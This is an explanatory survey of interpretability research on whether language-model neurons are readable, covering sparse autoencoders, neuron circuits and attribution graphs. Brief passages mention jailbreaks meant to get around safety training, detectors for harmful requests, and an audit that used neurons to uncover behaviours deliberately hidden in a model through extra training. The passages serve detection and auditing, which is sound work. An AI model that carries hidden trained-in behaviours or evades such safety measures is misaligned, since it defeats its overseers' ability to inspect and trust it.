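In language models, most single neurons seemed unreadable. Cammarata describes two measurements from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used an AI model to write explanations of neurons, and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. If the same share applied to GPT-3, about 80,000 of its 4.7 million neurons would be readable.

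Most researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that this method could split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features, as expected if those neurons held several features in superposition.

But a neuron may score 0 because it has no simple explanation, or because the rater may have looked at the wrong evidence. Jonas and Kording's experiments on a computer chip had shown how easily good methods can miss organisation that exists.

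### Two hundred neurons for a verb

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons made better circuits than people had thought. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural.

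The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activation, so that those neurons could no longer respond to the sentence. They then used two measures. Faithfulness is how much of the model's preference the chosen neurons preserve by themselves:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons)

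Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, and this gap is 1 point with every neuron fixed and 4.6 points with the circuit alone. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. The other measure, completeness, uses the same formula after fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the rest of the model alone. It should be close to zero, because otherwise neurons outside the circuit are also contributing to the task.

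About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect on both measures, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. The circuits were as small and as faithful as those researchers had built from sparse-autoencoder features, and they did not require training a second network.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had done so poorly in earlier comparisons. First, researchers had usually measured a block's output, after its second set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. Second, researchers had estimated each neuron's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which is noisy in deep models. A newer method that needs only one backward pass through the network closed the remaining gap.

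A small circuit is not necessarily easy to understand, because it could be unclear what any of its 200 neurons does. The verb sentences also followed four simple templates, so they were much more uniform than ordinary text. However, the researchers could interpret some neurons on another task, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the state as an intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer.

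### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata helped discover the cat-and-car neuron, and he says the early evidence convinced him that networks pack concepts arbitrarily. In October 2026, while at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argued that he and much of the field had misread that evidence. He calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

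He starts with the famous examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. If he is right, other V-shaped objects should activate it too. There is no reason to expect this if superposition put cats and cars on the same neuron only because they do not interfere with each other. This is worth testing because people who look hard enough can find some resemblance between almost any two things.

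Cammarata also returned to the circuit in which a car detector fed several dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network stored the car signal across the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, much as the cat, car and boat share two numbers. But he found no later neuron that uses the combination. It was the only such circuit the two had published, and he knows of none from anyone else.

His more substantial evidence is a retrained image model. InceptionV1's late layers learned badly because of problems in its design, and he thinks this is why their neurons looked incoherent. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, using more recent improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100 per cent in the new version.

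Cammarata then trained the new version at sizes spanning a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. Instead, neurons in his small networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's neurons. However, it depends on a person's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, and it does not show what happens in language models.

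### One main job

Cammarata reports a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

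Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. A neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B computes two weighted sums of its inputs, puts the first through a function that brings negative values close to zero, and multiplies the result by the second. The second sum can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its outgoing weights from the token's list instead of adding them. A neuron that is strongly positive for French and strongly negative for recipes would therefore count as two clean poles, although a reader who ignored the sign would call it polysemantic. Counting this way is reasonable, because the sign changes what the neuron does to the rest of the network, but it makes the 90 per cent harder to compare with the 1.7 per cent from 2023.

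Deciding what counts as one job also takes judgement. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic have grown by what he calls recursive generalisation, like a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated.

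Another neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*. At weaker activations it also responds to other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata's software classified some of its activations as unrelated functions, but many turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it only used the text before each token. He admits that the share of neurons with one function depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. He included a figure mainly because early readers had felt lost without one.

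### Descriptions that predict activations

Checking whether a label predicts what the neuron will do is a better test than asking whether the label sounds right. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, which appeared in November. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

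The researchers first asked how many neurons the model needs at once. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. The loss is the average error in predicting the next token, measured as a logarithm. A model with a loss of 2, for instance, would typically give the right token a probability of about 13.5 per cent. A loss 2.9 per cent higher would reduce that to about 12.8 per cent.

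They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. The rest had a few roles, and the researchers say that some neurons really are polysemantic. One neuron in the study dealt with Colorado and, rarely, with tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

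- A second AI model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then put back activations that an AI model had guessed from the description. In places where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that it could have repaired.
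- An AI model used the description to write new text, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

These tests are much more convincing than a person's impression that a label fits. The third is especially hard to pass with a vague or mistaken description. The first is easier to pass than it sounds, because random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a neuron. If the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of random passages, it will wrongly pick out about 50 in every 1,000. If the neuron is strongly active in only one passage in 1,000, nearly all the passages the judge picks out will be mistakes.

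The descriptions also work best when a neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its activations. Neurons are therefore readable mainly at these extremes.

### Weak activations and unusual text

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found the same division between strong and weak activations. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they tested how easily examples that activate one unit can be told apart from examples that activate another. Neurons did about as well as the features learned by a separately trained network when only the strongest activations were used, but clearly worse when examples were sampled from a neuron's whole range. They conclude that neurons are polysemantic over that broader range, meaning that their activations fall into several coherent groups.

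Neurons also did badly on very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best learned feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons matched 20.1 per cent of the phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer mixture-of-experts model that has many more neurons, so each can be more specialised. Still, many of the learned features were copies of single neurons. In late layers of the models they studied, these copies often accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

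A neuron can also look confusing because researchers have examined only what activates it and not what effect it has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for a text about password cracking and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, because the first text is about a program called John the Ripper and the second is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

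The password-and-Gospel neuron still responds to varied inputs, so someone who wants to know why it was active has to work out which of its causes was present. But it avoids one of the problems with the cat-and-car neuron, because its effect on later neurons is the same whichever input activated it.

All of these results come from particular collections of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) asks how the Goodfire methods would do on nonsense, on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on messages designed to get around its safety training. People want to look inside a model partly because it may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, so a description that predicts a neuron's activity in encyclopaedia articles is less useful if it fails on a message that makes the model dangerous.

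### Where superposition may still apply

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may occur elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that models use something like superposition in the lists of numbers that carry information from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that space is much scarcer in the lists. In GPT-3, 4.7 million neurons add their results to lists with 12,288 entries, so the neurons cannot each have their own entry. Another is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

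Interference in the lists makes connections between neurons hard to read. In the earlier example, suppose one neuron writes "cat" into the two numbers as (1, 0), and a later neuron reads "car" from them with the weights (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying the two gives a connection of −0.5 between the neurons. A reader might conclude that cats count as evidence against cars, when the connection is only a side effect of representing three features with two numbers.

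In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic still regard neurons as polysemantic. But they argue that even with a perfect set of readable features, the weights between them would include misleading connections that do nothing useful or even do harm. For example, two features that never occur together in real text could have a strong connection. Clean neurons would therefore not be enough to let someone read a model's weights like computer code.

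### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 320 neurons out of 4,096 came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the smallest number of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

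In all four families of dense models, which do not use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed more neurons in total.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
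| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increase varies a lot between families, partly because they cover different ranges of size. The number of neurons also doesn't measure how readable each one is, and inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent when this study came out. People who want tidy networks can cite the falling share, but the rising number matters more for reading them.

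The study also suggests that the Goodfire result looks a little better than it is. Tigges and colleagues left intact one shared expert, which processes every token. If we count that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them.

A router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends an expert mostly tokens about chemistry, the expert's neurons will seem to be about chemistry whatever they do. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers have not done this check on the model Goodfire used, where the router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

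### Readable parts and a graspable whole

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic reception online, but several researchers objected. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their views, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay offered little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he objected that the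 claim "stretches 'readable' too far".

Potts's complaint has been somewhat weaker since October, because the companion paper put descriptions of neurons through tests they could have failed. Hilton's is harder to answer. His 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts poles with one main job, while Hilton is talking about how a whole model works. A person can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

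Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had an accurate one-line label, reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons needed for one token would take about 79 hours at one label a second. For a 500-token answer, it would take four and a half years of nonstop reading. The reader would then know what the neurons had detected, but would still have to work out how they affected one another, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

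Narrow questions require much less reading than this calculation suggests. The 286,000 neurons are those the model needs to keep almost all of its predictive ability, including the probability it gives to every unlikely word. To explain why Llama 3.1 8B gives "are" a higher probability than "is", Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons, whose labels a person could read in less than four minutes.

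Whether single neurons can be read also depends on how many of a model's behaviors can be explained by a few neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly do the same job. They used ten million prompts to find neurons that often mattered together, then tested each group on new prompts by removing either the group or the other neurons in the same layers.

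One group of six neurons in six layers makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word was "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. When the researchers removed the six neurons, the most likely word became "crucial". On a random set of prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the probability of the model's most likely word by 42 percentage points on average. Keeping the six and removing nearly all of the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers changed it by only 8 points.

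Labels for single neurons can mislead even in a group this small. The effects of the six neurons add up, so removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several does a lot. A researcher who switched off neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, which help with grammar, closing brackets, copying names from earlier in a text, and arithmetic. But a group of up to 128 neurons could account for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction on only 10.3 per cent of new prompts. When they required this of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers, the figure dropped to 3.3 per cent. The search may have missed small groups for some of the remaining prompts, and others may involve so many neurons at once that no small group exists.

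People can use readable neurons without understanding the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to look for harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor discover behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through extra training. The auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and concentrate on the ones that had changed instead of reading them all.

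## Splitting activity into features and tracing circuits, from 2022

After experiments with toy models in 2022 suggested that networks store features in superposition, researchers tried to split a network's activations into features that each have one meaning. They used sparse dictionary learning, a technique already familiar in neuroscience. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used it in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

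### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x approximately from that list.

- Encoder: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
- Loss: |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The encoder computes each feature like an ordinary neuron, with its own weights, wᵢ, and bias, cᵢ. For each feature, the decoder has a direction, dᵢ, which is an arrow of length 1 in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant list of numbers, b, to get x̂, the rebuilt copy of x. The loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty of λ times the total feature activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy of x.

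The earlier example of superposition stored three features in two numbers, with cat as (1, 0), car as (−0.5, 0.87) and boat as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder uses these arrows both as encoder weights and as directions, all its biases are zero, and λ is 0.1. The network's two numbers are (0.9, 0.1). The encoder computes:

- cat: 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9
- car: −0.5 × 0.9 + 0.87 × 0.1 = −0.36, which becomes 0
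- boat: −0.5 × 0.9 − 0.87 × 0.1 = −0.54, which becomes 0

The decoder rebuilds the activity as 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the loss is 0.1. A reader now has "cat, 0.9" instead of two numbers that could each relate to cats, cars or boats.

The penalty also tends to make features a little weaker than they should be. If the encoder gave 0.85 for the cat, the error would rise to 0.0125, but the penalty would fall to 0.085, and the total would be slightly lower, at 0.0975.

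In a real network, nobody knows the arrows in advance, so training has to find them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, note that determining exactly which features produced a list of activations is NP-hard. They chose the autoencoder partly because it is a weak method. A stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder does much the same kind of calculation as a block of neurons.

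### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train networks whose neurons would be easy to interpret from the start, by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, some neurons responded to several things.

Training to reduce loss can favour a neuron with two meanings even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common clues, each followed by a different word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first clue, the model can predict that clue's word with certainty, but it has to give the other three words a probability of one third each. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two clues, the model always gives the right word a probability of one half, which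 lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers turned to autoencoders instead and tested them on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion samples of the neurons' activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Many of its features responded to a clear subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and the researchers argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They left open whether the model is really made of such features or whether features are only a convenient description.

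In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, with about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

The features covered famous people, countries, kinds of computer code, and abstract subjects such as inner conflict. The best-known feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions in several languages and to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

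Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features just duplicated the model's neurons. In a random sample of features, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations. Its predictions were much better for the features. The later argument that neurons are readable, at least when strongly active, casts some doubt on whether such comparisons were fair.

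### Changing a feature

A label could fit the text that activates a feature without correctly describing what the feature does. To check this, Templeton and colleagues held features at artificial values while the model ran. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The researchers tested another feature more thoroughly. It was active when Python code contained the misspelt variable "rihgt", and when the same mistake appeared in two other programming languages. It was not active on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it was not detecting typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero and other faults in code. When the researchers gave the model correct code and increased the feature's activation, the model made up an error message. When they gave it faulty code and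 set the activation far below zero, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

A third feature was active on functions that add numbers. The researchers increased its activation while the model was evaluating a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

These experiments are good evidence that the features affect what the model does. But setting a feature to five or ten times its highest activation takes the model far outside its normal working range, and might have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues also tried the milder test of setting features to zero. In one prompt, John said that he wanted to be alone, and the model had to choose between "sad" and "happy". The two features that mattered most to "sad" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness.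 Some of the most active features, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", mattered much less, so a list of active features is a poor guide to why a network gave its answer.

The names of features can also mislead. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, and the name fits only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had already found that the feature's weaker activations were less specific and that it also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, but they argued that the strongest activations affect the model most.

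### What the dictionary leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even with the largest autoencoder. An autoencoder was likely to have a feature for a concept only if the concept was common enough in the training text. They estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest had only about 12 million, because 65 per cent of its 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

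Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones miss, and they also split existing features into narrower ones. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had 11. Nobody knows which number is right, or whether there is a right number.

The sparsity penalty can make matters worse by favouring features that combine two ideas. In the small example, a picture with a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87). The decoder can rebuild this from cat and car at full strength, for a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the autoencoder has a spare feature, it can learn the direction (0.5, 0.87) as "cat with car" and reduce the penalty to 0.1. When such pictures are common, training will favour the combined feature, although a person would probably prefer the two separate ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among several signs that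 sparse descriptions are not always readable.

The rebuilt activations are also imperfect. When researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the error is not just random noise, so dictionaries may leave out something systematic. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but people would learn nothing from one so large that it had a separate feature for every example.

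### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge features by an automatic score, based on how well an AI model can tell from a written description of a feature which words activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They replaced the weights of open language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations.

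In many cases, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores overlapped in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, but the trained versions still scored higher in the smallest models. In a control test, the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that a random network can have readable features because it turns the same word into the same numbers each time, which lets an autoencoder find a feature for that word. A description of the feature will be correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the score didn't capture. Features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a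 wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract ideas.

The experiments in which Templeton and colleagues changed features do not have this weakness. A network with random weights produces nonsense, so raising a feature could not make it report a sum instead of a product. But researchers can run those experiments on only a few features, and their main evidence about the rest was the automatic score.

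### A simpler classifier does better

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Some requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a harmful instruction contained. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included new jailbreaks.

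They compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the model's activations whose weights are learned from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single feature could separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

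The features did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless examples in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could discover such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call autoencoders useless. They acknowledged that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder would be right not to have a feature for it.

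The comparison also weakens the case for this particular use of interpretability more than the case for interpretability as a whole. To train a probe, someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. Templeton and colleagues had asked their model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it responded that it had. Looking through the active features, they noticed one for inner conflict. When they increased its activation, the model responded that it could not forget. They say they might not have thought of looking for that concept beforehand. A probe can also detect that a request is harmful, but its weights do not explain how the model came to represent that.

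### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, for diagramming the steps behind one token of a model's output.

The researchers first build a replacement model. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate what the blocks of neurons do. It is similar to an autoencoder, which copies the activations at one place in a network. Each of the transcoder's features takes as input the token's list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The researchers then replace the neurons with these features and leave the attention steps unchanged.

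The replacement only roughly copies the original model. For a small model with 18 layers, a replacement built from a transcoder with ten million features predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction to the copy wherever its features fail to match the original's activations, and they fix its attention shares at the values the original computed for that prompt. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original.

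They draw an attribution graph from it. Its nodes (points) are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the arrow between them has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.8, the "Austin" feature receives 4 in total. Half of that comes from "Texas", and the fifth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

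Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation. The program does not look for the smallest possible circuit, which is often computationally infeasible to find.

A person then reads the remaining features and groups those with the same role. When the small model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three of its features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

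Finally, researchers check the graph by intervening on the original model. If the graph shows one group of features activating another, suppressing the first group should weaken the second and change the output accordingly.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have found the state first and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

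The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that makes the model name a capital. This group and the Texas features together activated features for saying "Austin". The second was a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

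In the most convincing test, the researchers used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the model's features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. Some similar swaps with places that are not American states also worked, but the replacement features had to be activated more strongly.

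Part of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the direct effects in earlier layers have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

The researchers also used the method to try to show that the model does not plan its rhymes, but they found that it sometimes does. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" activated before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

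Addition allowed an unusually precise check of the diagram, which was right about the general organisation but wrong about a detail. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the total along one path and computed the last digit along another. When researchers suppressed features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

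### Prompts that the method cannot explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some failures come from holding the attention shares fixed. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model picked out the name because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*,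 later added feature-based explanations of attention to the graphs.

Unusual text is harder to analyze. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malicious software written with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused the request, but nobody could trace why. Developers particularly want to understand how a model handles such prompts.

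The graphs also show only active features, though a model's answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. The researchers found this by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, since a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left out the suppressed features. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

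Finally, the patched copy may reach the right output by different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew from layer to layer, especially in size.

### More parts, each easier to read

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one of these graphs takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per graph, tracing every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. The true figure is probably higher, because each new token makes the text longer and the next graph larger. Someone who wants to understand a single puzzling word would need only one graph, if it was among the quarter that give insight.

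Dictionary learning makes each part of a network easier to read by creating more parts, which bears directly on the argument that networks are too large for people to understand. The one-layer model had 512 neurons, and its largest dictionary had 256 times as many features. At one label a second, a person would need about 139 days without sleep to read the labels of the 12 million working features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet.

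Sparsity makes up for much of this. Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, so a person could read their labels in five minutes. Ameisen and colleagues say that features have to be understandable one at a time so that nobody needs to think about all of them at once. This is Miller's way around the limits of memory, and it works as long as the features can be considered separately.

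But features also have to be connected to explain an answer, and even a pruned graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Stronger pruning makes a graph easier to follow but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym to four sizes. Their completeness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

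| Nodes kept | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
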